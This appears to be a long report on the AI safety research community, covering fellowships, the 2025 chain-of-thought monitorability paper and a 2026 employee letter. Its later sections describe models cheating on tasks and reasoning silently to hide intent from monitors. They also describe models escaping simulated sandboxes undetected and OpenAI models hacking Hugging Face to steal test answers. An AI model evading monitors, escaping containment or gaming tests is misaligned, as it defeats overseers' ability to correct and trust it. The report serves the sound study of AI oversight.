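Some academics complain instead that safety researchers listen mainly to one another. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Language processing researchers told Transformer that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group compared research on AI "scheming" with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which committed researchers read too much into what the animals did.

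The usual defence of publishing without peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some reviewers use a chatbot to write their reviews. Most machine learning researchers now rely on papers posted online before any review. The community's isolation was also not entirely its own choice, because for a long time, Krueger says, most academics regarded its concerns as "very fringe".

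These are good reasons not to wait for a journal, but weaker reasons not to seek out critics, because a researcher can send a draft to a hostile reader in an afternoon. When someone posted the abstract of Ahmed and colleagues' study on LessWrong, it drew three comments, all about its writing, formatting or authorship. One thread proves little, but a community curious about how outsiders saw it might have had more to say.

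In July 2026, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed eight explicit principles for the field, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for several such practices. Nine seriously discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show that safety research is worse in this respect than the rest of machine learning.

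Insularity can make the community a better or a worse check on employers. A researcher whose friends, housemates and future colleagues all read the same forum has a lot to lose by behaving badly in front of them. But if the forum's readers share a mistaken idea of what a responsible lab looks like, the researcher may never hear a serious argument against it. Even criticism of the field can be funded from within it. Transformer, which criticised the field, discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also one of the field's largest funders.

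### The four questions

Participants in the dispute had no common standard for whether Anthropic should pause, but they came much closer to agreeing that a company should admit when it breaks a promise it let people rely on. Anthropic, by contrast, presented the change as a revision to what it called a living document. Some of the evidence predates the dispute, including Hubinger's exchange and the private assurances that Habryka remembers. Other claims to foresight are harder to check. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said he had never believed in the policy, a commenter on LessWrong warned about hearsay and hindsight.

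At least one employee treated that standard as binding. Thomas admitted acting poorly, in front of the people who had been misled, which went further than agreeing that clarity would have been better. Karnofsky's admission was on the company's behalf, and Hubinger did not think he had misled anyone. The employee with written conditions for quitting plainly took them seriously, but had chosen them personally and was the only judge of whether Anthropic had met them.

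The threads contain little evidence of sacrifice. Replying to critics takes time and can be unpleasant, and a public admission of poor judgement may be awkward at work, but none of these employees gave up a job or shares to make one. Resigning, as Jacob Coxon did, is a much bigger sacrifice. Former employees who had signed the secret agreements did face a penalty for speaking, until Anthropic lifted it.

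Unlike the employees, most of their critics did not depend on Anthropic for their pay, which helps explain how blunt they could be, though many had friends at the company and some might one day want donations from its staff. The critics were also free to judge Anthropic because they had no power over it. An employee could lose an argument to Habryka and still go back to work under the new policy the next day.

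## Fellowships, workshops and shared offices

Fellowships influence people's careers much more than the forums do. A fellowship in AI safety pays people for a few months to do research under an experienced mentor, who may later recommend them for a job. Many fellows have never worked for a frontier developer, so the community has a chance to teach them its standards before they learn an employer's. But many mentors work for frontier developers, and some developers now run their own fellowships.

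### How MATS works

MATS, which stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, is the largest of these programmes. It began as a pilot with five participants and is now a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, described it at length in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026. (The host has donated to MATS, and MATS sponsors the podcast.)

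According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants first choose broad research areas, called tracks. Those who do well then apply to streams within a track, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. Streams and applicants rank each other, and a matching process gives each successful applicant a single offer. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. After a language model screened and graded them, about 600 applied to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers.

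Fellows in the next MATS cohort, which starts in January 2027, will get $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, plus housing, travel and most meals. They will meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan and present their results at a symposium. Some will stay for another six or 12 months. To do so, they need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied for an extension.

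Mentors therefore have a lot of power over people they don't employ. Suppose Joan had found the flaw in the safety tool as a fellow, with a mentor from the lab that built it. Nobody at the lab could have ordered her to hold the paper. But if her mentor had asked her to wait four months and she had refused, she could have lost the extension, a good reference and perhaps a job at the lab.

### The mentors and the money

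Kidd's list of mentors includes Ethan Perez and Sam Marks of Anthropic, and Neel Nanda and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. It also includes people from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who leads the nonprofit LawZero. MATS also advertised mentors from OpenAI for autumn 2026. A fellow might work under a lab employee or someone whose job is to test that lab's models.

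At MATS, a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations rates prospective mentors. MATS does not name committee members without their consent. *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* compares this to anonymous peer review, which lets people judge candidly without fear of reprisals. That is a reasonable defence, but the anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking how many committee members work for labs. The committee has tended to rate governance researchers lower than technical ones, and only about a tenth of the programme was on governance in January 2026. MATS adds some mentors for variety, partly in case the committee is biased.

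The programme's independence from the labs comes mostly from its philanthropic funding. Kidd discusses Coefficient Giving more than any other funder, and Transformer describes the donors behind MATS and similar programmes as a "tight circle". On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd said that MATS had built its committee from the experts Coefficient Giving consulted. The interviewer saw choosing mentors to please a funder as a warning sign. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had discussed the choice of research with MATS early on, but had left that choice to MATS for at least two and a half years.

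The labs' main contribution is their employees' time. Companies that sell access to models can also donate usage credits, which Kidd said many organisations like to do. MATS could probably continue without the credits, but it would be very different without mentors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Where the graduates go

More than 500 researchers have taken part in MATS, according to its latest figures, from 2026. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work directly on AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. The 80% is hard to use here because it combines very different careers, such as safety jobs at Anthropic and jobs at government institutes. Kidd gave the same percentage in January and said it included independent researchers living on grants.

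*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside count by Clay, examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked for frontier labs outside their safety teams. This estimate excludes lab safety staff, who matter most for the question of outside standards. Clay produced these numbers quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition of safety work, and presents them as a rough guide.

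In an older follow-up, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participants in its 2024 extension phase five months after it ended. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, 22% were working on a PhD and 17% had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person joined a lab in a technical role outside safety. The labs' safety teams have grown a great deal since then (Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year), so fellows today probably have a better chance of joining one.

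### Fellowships run by the companies

Anthropic began its own fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, each with a mentor from the company. It now runs several four-month cohorts a year. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows receive a stipend of $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend is 2.4 times what MATS pays, though MATS also provides housing.

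More than 80% of the first cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program produced papers, and more than 40% then joined Anthropic full-time. If that cohort was as large as planned, Anthropic hired about five to seven people. Many of the others took safety jobs elsewhere, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary.

The programme has also moved beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems. Skills in both areas are useful for safety research, but companies also need them to build more capable models.

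OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship for outside researchers on 6 April. Its priorities include safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. The first cohort started in September and will finish in February 2027, so there is no hiring record yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. Planning a fellowship would take more than a few hours, so the timing doesn't prove a motive. Still, fellows who stay for less than five months can't replace permanent staff who know the company and can argue with its managers.

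Anthropic's fellows work on questions that Anthropic considers important. At MATS, the mentor sets the agenda, so a fellow with an Anthropic mentor may end up with much the same project as an Anthropic fellow. But the MATS fellow could have applied to work with someone else and doesn't rely on Anthropic for a stipend.

Control of the results is less one-sided than the choice of topics. Employers normally own what their staff produce, but MATS fellows are grant recipients, not employees, so anyone else would need a separate agreement to claim their work. Anthropic expects its fellows to aim for a public output, usually a paper, and to work mainly with open models and public interfaces, so other people can repeat the experiments and fellows can continue them after they leave. A public paper also helps its author get a job elsewhere, whoever holds the legal rights.

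### Shared offices and conferences

Constellation is a nonprofit with a research centre in Berkeley where outside researchers mix with people from the labs. It runs the five-month *Astra Fellowship*, which has a stipend of $8,400 a month and has offered mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that OpenAI's fellows can also work at Constellation. A fellow funded by OpenAI may therefore work near someone with a mentor at Anthropic. Similar offices include the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) and FAR Labs in Berkeley.

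Kidd told Into AI Safety that people in these offices learn a lot that nobody publishes, partly because some of them can't say publicly what they believe about AI safety without looking bad. This could make an office a better check on a company than a forum is. Readers of a forum would see only that Joan's paper came out in October, but someone who had lunch with her every week might find out why. But her friends could not use what she told them without betraying her confidence, so people outside the office would not find out.

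The same closeness can make people reluctant to criticise. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab, and METR has disclosed such ties. People who live elsewhere have much less contact with the group. Kidd's interviewer, who lives in Colorado, asked what people outside the Bay Area should do. Kidd thought a three-month fellowship would give them much of the benefit, but likened moving to the Bay Area for safety work to moving to Los Angeles to act.

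Regular talks also bring these people together. During the 2024 extension, MATS started a weekly talk series at LISA, which LISA's team later took over. Speakers from Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, gave talks there on other days. The same cohort visited Google DeepMind's London offices to meet its safety researchers and pitch their projects. For fellows who wanted jobs there, the visit was surely also a chance to impress a potential employer.

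The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) draws a more varied crowd, from universities, industry, nonprofits and government. Unlike conferences that focus on AI ethics, it attracts many technical safety researchers. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly from the 2026 meeting, about 71% of whom worked in academia. Technical researchers valued studies of human participants less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. A lab researcher at this conference would therefore meet people with quite different ideas of what good evidence is, though only for a few days a year.

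Organizations other than companies sometimes sponsor these events. MATS sponsored NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, as part of its first serious attempt at advertising.

### Does early training outlast a job?

Supporters of fellowships hope that people who train in the community will stay loyal to it after they join a company. Personal ties do seem to last. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them and got 123 replies. Alumni most often mentioned improved skills (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The alumni who reply to such surveys are probably the most satisfied.

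Fellows with the same lab mentor can take different paths. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes Nina Panickssery, who worked in 2023 with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who later defended the company's scaling policy on LessWrong. She joined Anthropic and has since mentored MATS fellows herself. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Hubinger mentored in the previous cohort, founded Apollo Research and told MATS that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. So having a mentor from a lab doesn't commit a fellow to the lab's side. But lasting ties to MATS are weak evidence of loyalty to the outside community, since a lab employee who returns as a mentor, as Panickssery did, serves both groups.

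MATS may not give its fellows a shared view of the danger. *Simon Lermen's Shortform* quotes Oliver Habryka's complaint that half the participants finish the programme unable to explain why AI might be an existential risk. Lermen, who had been a fellow twice, thought this somewhat true, although most people in his later cohort were very worried about AI. His earlier cohort had to take a course on the basics of AI safety before starting, but the later one did not.

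Lermen suggested testing applicants on the main arguments for AI risk. One commenter objected that people can build good tools for safety research without believing those arguments. Another replied that an early-career programme can't hold its graduates to account, so it can best influence them by selecting for and encouraging the right motives. The second commenter is more persuasive about what happens after the fellowship, because researchers need more than technical skill to know when to object to a manager's decision. But if MATS followed this advice and chose people who already cared, it would be even harder to tell whether the training had changed them.

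### Do the labs teach their standards first?

The opposite worry is that fellows who want to join a lab adopt its standards in advance, as Merton's theory would predict. Higher pay gives them a reason to learn what labs want. Kidd guessed that a junior engineer at a frontier lab earns around $350,000 a year, and put research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though that may have gone up since.

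MATS also studies what employers want. In 2024 it interviewed 31 senior people in the field, which yams, Jones and colleagues say was meant to help it keep meeting the needs of safety teams. But those teams include nonprofits, and the employers Kidd described mostly wanted coding ability, research experience and management skills. A fellow can learn to program to Anthropic's standard without adopting the company's opinion on when to publish bad news.

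The labs may have more influence over which problems fellows think are worth solving. In the mid-2020s many newcomers took up mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of how a model produces its answers. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called this enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. A participant in the thread that Lermen started recalled that a third to a half of the projects in one 2024 cohort were in this area. By January 2026, interpretability of all kinds made up 26% of the programme.

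Anthropic's taste may explain some of this, but interpretability also suits fellows for practical reasons. Kidd said that people outside the labs do excellent interpretability work with smaller, openly available models, whereas research on how weaker models can supervise stronger ones benefits more from access to frontier models.

The worry is more serious for the companies' own fellowships. An Anthropic fellow spends four months on the company's questions, with its staff as mentors and a good chance of a job at the end. Fellows who go elsewhere may still take the company's way of thinking to a nonprofit or a university. There is no direct evidence that they do, and writing public papers gives them some protection against becoming secretive.

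### What a follow-up study would need

A useful study would question people before they applied, when they finished and after a few years in a job. It could give them cases like Joan's and ask how long she may wait and whose opinion they would care about. It would also have to follow people who nearly got in, to separate the effects of training from those of selection. MATS already has suitable records, because each stream ranks its applicants and puts some on a waiting list. If those who just missed an offer later gave the same answers as those who just got one, the programme probably hadn't changed anyone's standards.

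A study comparing 120 fellows with 120 people who nearly got in would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 18 percentage points or more. Pooling three such cohorts would lower that threshold to about 11 points. The study would also need each person's employer, team and mentor's employer, and a record of what they did when they disagreed with a manager, since it is easy to say what one would do in a hypothetical case.

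MATS has advertised for an analyst to measure its results. The job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, says the findings will help MATS choose mentors and fellows. Hiring an analyst should produce better data, but alumni who hope to be mentors may not want to tell MATS that its training had no effect on them, or that they kept quiet about a problem at work. Someone independent of both MATS and the labs should collect those answers.

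### The four questions

Fellowships have a standard that people trained in safety should not go on to make AI more capable, and some labs' recruiters would not share it. Participants in Lermen's thread said it would be a bad outcome if fellows did good research and then took capabilities jobs at OpenAI. The standard isn't universal, since Anthropic's fellowship now trains people in skills that are useful for both safety and capabilities work.

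Clay estimates that only 4.5% of alumni work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. A binding norm against such jobs could explain this, but so could a lack of offers or a preference for safety work that people had before they applied. Some graduates have not treated the norm as binding.

People who could have had a lab job but work for a nonprofit can give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, a considerable sacrifice to uphold a standard. But most of the 2024 fellows wanted a lab job and failed to get one, so some alumni at nonprofits may be there because it was their second choice.

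The company programmes depend entirely on the companies. MATS does not need their money, but it needs their staff as mentors, and a lab that took offence could tell its researchers to stop mentoring. Kidd still called the race between frontier developers "very reckless" in an interview meant partly to attract applicants. He was speaking of the companies in general, and elsewhere in the interview he declined to use any particular lab as an example.

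## The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, written across companies

People who train together often end up at competing companies, but they can still write papers together. In July 2025, 41 people from AI companies, nonprofits, universities and the British government published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It asked developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' chains of thought, one of the few ways of seeing what a model is about to do. At the time, no leading company had much reason to refuse. A year later, OpenAI released a model that was harder to monitor, and several of the paper's authors argued about it in public.

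### Why readable reasoning helps

Today's strongest models usually work through a problem in ordinary language, in a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI system can read this text and flag anything suspicious, so the developer can block the action or ask a person to review it. Models that were about to cheat on a task have often written things like "Let's hack" first.

Korbak and colleagues gave a structural reason to expect chain-of-thought monitoring to work on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce text one small piece at a time and pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the text the model has already written, so the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory for any long series of steps. On easier tasks, it may tend to write out its reasoning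 without needing to, so a monitor can catch some misbehaviour but can't rule it out.

Training could remove this advantage. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer, not for its reasoning, so the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. If they also reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. New designs could also let a model do more of its reasoning internally, in numbers that nobody can read.

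### What the authors asked for

The authors made three requests of frontier developers:

1. Develop standard ways of measuring how monitorable a model is.
2. Publish the results in system cards (the reports that companies release with new models) once credible measures exist.
3. Take monitorability into account when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

None of these recommendations forbids anything. The authors suggested that a company tempted by a less readable design might consider whether to go ahead, and then explain its decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the company might go back to an earlier version of the model, or accept a small loss in return for a much better-behaved one. The authors also warned that firm commitments to protect today's chains of thought could get in the way of better safety methods. A company could follow all this advice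 and still release a model that is hard to monitor, as long as it had weighed the risk and published the results.

### Who signed it

Google DeepMind employed 11 of the 41 authors, OpenAI six and Anthropic five. Another six worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), four at Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and Magic, and nine at nonprofits and universities. The three leading labs supplied 54% of the authors, but they employ only about 14% of the technical safety researchers on McAleese's list. Of the four experts who endorsed the paper, Geoffrey Hinton was at the University of Toronto and the other three worked for AI companies.

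The two first authors came from outside the companies. Tomek Korbak was at AISI, though he had previously worked at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, as did their coauthor Jasmine Wang, also from AISI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, the three recalled that they had started the paper before joining the company, so they did not learn the standard there. Korbak joined specifically to work on monitorability, and OpenAI seems to have hired people who already cared about the problem.

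Some of the other signatories ran the research that the paper was supposed to influence. Google DeepMind's 11 included Shane Legg, one of its founders. OpenAI's six included Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer. Five of those six had also signed an earlier OpenAI paper about monitoring what models write as they reason. OpenAI was thus already promoting the method, and its managers did not need outsiders to persuade them. A note on the first page states that the authors were giving their own views and not necessarily their employers', so executives could sign without committing their companies to anything.

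### What the companies measured and published

OpenAI took up the request for better measurements within six months, introducing a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025. The related paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reported that frontier models were then "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The companies' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, was also in favour, and its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends making monitorability a key measure in decisions about developing and deploying models.

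In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought when told to do so. This was reassuring because it suggested that they would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI published these figures in Astra's system card, along with an overall fall in monitorability. It added that if the trend continued, it would probably soon be much less confident in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post that quotes the card, argues that OpenAI should already have lost much of that confidence.

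The objection is fair, but OpenAI followed the paper's recommendation by measuring monitorability and publishing an unflattering result. According to the same post, Anthropic also admitted in a risk report that it had accidentally trained models on their chains of thought, which the 2025 paper had warned might make the reasoning less honest. Such reporting is also becoming less voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the European Union's code of practice, companies file it with the EU's AI Office.

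### Did anyone reject a less readable design?

Early that month The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times. This lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down. The 2025 paper had cited research on this technique as a possible threat to monitoring.

Pachocki replied about four hours later that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater capability and said the new technique had contributed little. The LessWrong post's author doubts that greater capability can account for so large a fall, but thinks OpenAI used far less recurrent depth than it could have, partly to protect the chain of thought. If so, the company did hold back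 for the sake of the standard, but outsiders cannot check how much performance it gave up.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Marcus (2026) used the 2025 paper to make a similar case in *Red Alert*, but the paper contains no such red line. Many people in the community seem to have come to believe in a stricter rule than the one in the paper between 2025 and 2026, or perhaps they had believed in it all along.

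The coauthors' reactions partly matched where they worked. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, thought this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, and his colleague Buck Shlegeris was extremely concerned. Korbak, then at OpenAI, did not think the design was the main cause. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about Astra itself, but feared that companies would gradually go further. Loyalty could explain the difference, but so could what each of them knew. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were reacting to a news report, while Korbak had been investigating the cause for weeks. Korbak also said publicly, while still working for OpenAI, that he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

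Greenblatt also had a practical reason to care. He had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the investigators relied heavily on chains of thought. A model that reasons silently is a problem for its developer too, but the developer has other records and can run more experiments, while outside investigators usually have far less to work with.

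Not all OpenAI staff accepted the standard. Joshua Achiam argued that chains of thought were too brittle for the industry to organise its safety work around. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is a poor reason to break it early, especially with no replacement ready.

### The attempt at a commitment

By 2026 the paper's first authors wanted something firmer than they had asked for in 2025. Korbak said he would love the frontier labs to commit to never training an unmonitorable model at the largest scale, and Wang called for a standard that several labs would adopt together. Balesni was coordinating work on such commitments across companies. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and believed that senior people at OpenAI supported it. They added that the leak to The Information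 had undermined the work.

This doesn't appear to have led to a joint commitment so far. The closest is a promise in Astra's system card that OpenAI will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models will behave well. OpenAI didn't name the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when it has reached it.

Making a commitment was harder than writing the paper because it would rule out designs that might make models better. This creates the same collective action problem as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. A joint commitment would solve the problem if the companies trusted one another to keep it, but competitors may also face legal difficulties in agreeing on what not to build.

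### Models became harder to monitor

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the decline more closely. The researchers could not measure monitorability perfectly, so they studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models got better at silent reasoning as they got better at predicting text, the main aim of the first stage of training. Some design changes also improved silent reasoning. Models could get better at controlling their chains of thought through later training by trial and error or through training on text written by other models. The researchers concluded that models would become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent.

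Pachocki was also an author of this study, as was Korbak, with a note that he had done the work while at OpenAI. The company had dismissed him the month before, but it still published, under his name, a result that supported his warnings.

In May, the UK's AISI predicted that overseeing AI systems would get harder. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on tests of models before release, that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. No model AISI had previously tested could solve problems that would take more than about six minutes.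 AISI had cautioned in Astra's system card that an earlier version of this estimate might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

AISI also tested a fallback: watching what models do and ignoring what they write. It told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what an AI agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, developers can't simply rely on watching actions if chains of thought stop being useful.

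Some of the decline may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. It helped all three models they tried it on, each of which they or others had made less monitorable. If the method also works on frontier models, companies will have more choice over whether monitorability declines, and they will have to say what they are willing to spend to prevent it.

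Outsiders still find it hard to compare companies. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted on 5 December, draganover (2026) called on every frontier lab to publish how text prediction relates to silent reasoning in its models, as OpenAI had done. draganover also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

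### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together by running their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both companies published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

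This exercise exposed the companies to more embarrassment than the monitorability paper did, because letting a competitor's staff look for faults in your products and publish what they find is harder than signing a recommendation. Anthropic's praise for o3 also suggests that its researchers weren't just trying to make a rival look bad. But the risk was still limited, since the models were already on sale and both companies had agreed to the tests. The researchers were also judging a competitor with their managers' approval, which is much easier than criticising their own employer.

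### What a shared byline can show

The monitorability paper shows that people at competing companies could agree on a text and had the working relationships to produce it. Those relationships matter because someone who has written a paper with people at three other organisations knows whom to call when something goes wrong. The paper is weaker evidence of how strongly any one author felt, since signing a 41-person position paper may take no more than reading a draft and agreeing with most of it.

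Companies also influence which papers appear. If OpenAI reviews papers as thoroughly as its former employee told Transformer, those published will mostly be ones the company finds acceptable. In July 2025 OpenAI could easily accept this one, because its researchers found chains of thought useful for their own work and the authors were asking every competitor to do the same things. Joint papers therefore give a misleading picture of what coauthors agree on, because the public never sees the ones that a company refused to let its employees sign.

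Signing a paper can still affect what the signer says later. Constantin's article is largely about Pachocki having signed the paper that people were now quoting at OpenAI. He could hardly reply that monitorability didn't matter, and he accepted that it did. Achiam, who had not signed, felt free to reject the whole idea. But Achiam might have declined to sign in 2025 if asked, so the difference may show only who agreed with the paper to begin with.

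Judging whether coauthors would stand by the text against their employer requires knowing what OpenAI's signatories said inside the company before Astra came out. If one of them argued for delaying the model or going back to a more monitorable version, and lost some influence by doing so, that would be good evidence that coauthors would stand by it. The published documents don't show whether anyone did this.

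### The four questions

In 2025 the community's standard was nearly the same as the employers', since executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had helped set it. A real difference emerged the following year, when many people outside OpenAI, and a few inside it, wanted a firm limit on unreadable designs, while the company wanted to keep using a little recurrent depth and decide for itself how much was too much.

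Pachocki and Korbak both treated themselves as accountable to the standard. Each explained Astra's design by reference to it, and neither claimed that the decline was harmless. Achiam's objection shows that they were not simply saying what OpenAI expected its staff to say.

OpenAI probably lost some trust by publishing the decline, and it may have given up some performance by limiting recurrent depth. It still released the model. Those who signed the paper lost almost nothing by doing so. Korbak, Balesni and Wang later lost their jobs, but they and the company disagree about whether their work with outsiders broke any rules.

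The labs employed more than half of the authors and control most of the evidence on whether anyone is following the paper's advice. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, so independent researchers can't repeat the most worrying tests. Even AISI, which the British government funds, couldn't finish testing how Astra behaves as an agent before the system card came out.

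## The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement about slowing AI development. Like the monitorability paper a year earlier, it was signed by people from rival labs, but in far larger numbers. Pachocki, Chen, Nanda and Wang signed both.

### What the signatories wanted

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) mainly warned about AI systems taking over AI research. It said that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that society might need more time. But competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the technical or political tools to slow all frontier AI development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

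The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The statement doesn't specify the tools, but governments would at least need a way to verify that a slowdown was happening. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz points to research suggesting that someone with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector might use this to check a company's account of what its computers had been doing.

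The letter probably benefited from coming a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment to steal the test answers.

### Who signed

The list grew to 1,171 names soon after launch and 1,224 by the next day. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, found 1,324 in early August, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 in September.

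The best breakdown of signatories by company comes from *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir posted on launch day. Andrew Trask compared slightly later counts with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz quotes his figures.

| Company | Signatories at launch | Share of the list | Share of staff (Trask) |
|---|---|---|---|
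| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

Trask's figure for Google is probably too high. He seems to have divided by Google DeepMind's headcount alone, but some signatories worked elsewhere at Google. Mowshowitz noticed that almost nobody from xAI had signed.

Most signatories were not safety researchers. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's count had signed, two-thirds of the names at launch would have been other people's. The signatories included a recruiter, an account executive and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic. Joseph wrote that models were doing more of that work every month. Either the safety community's worry about automated research had spread well beyond its members, or people like Joseph had come to share it independently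 by watching research become automated.

### Where the letter came from

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. It is unclear who paid for it or how the organisers verified signatories' employers. They must have circulated it inside the companies before launch to collect so many names. They also knew the real name of at least one pseudonymous signatory. An OpenAI employee known online as roon had signed with their real name, but said the organisers thought "roon" would be cooler.

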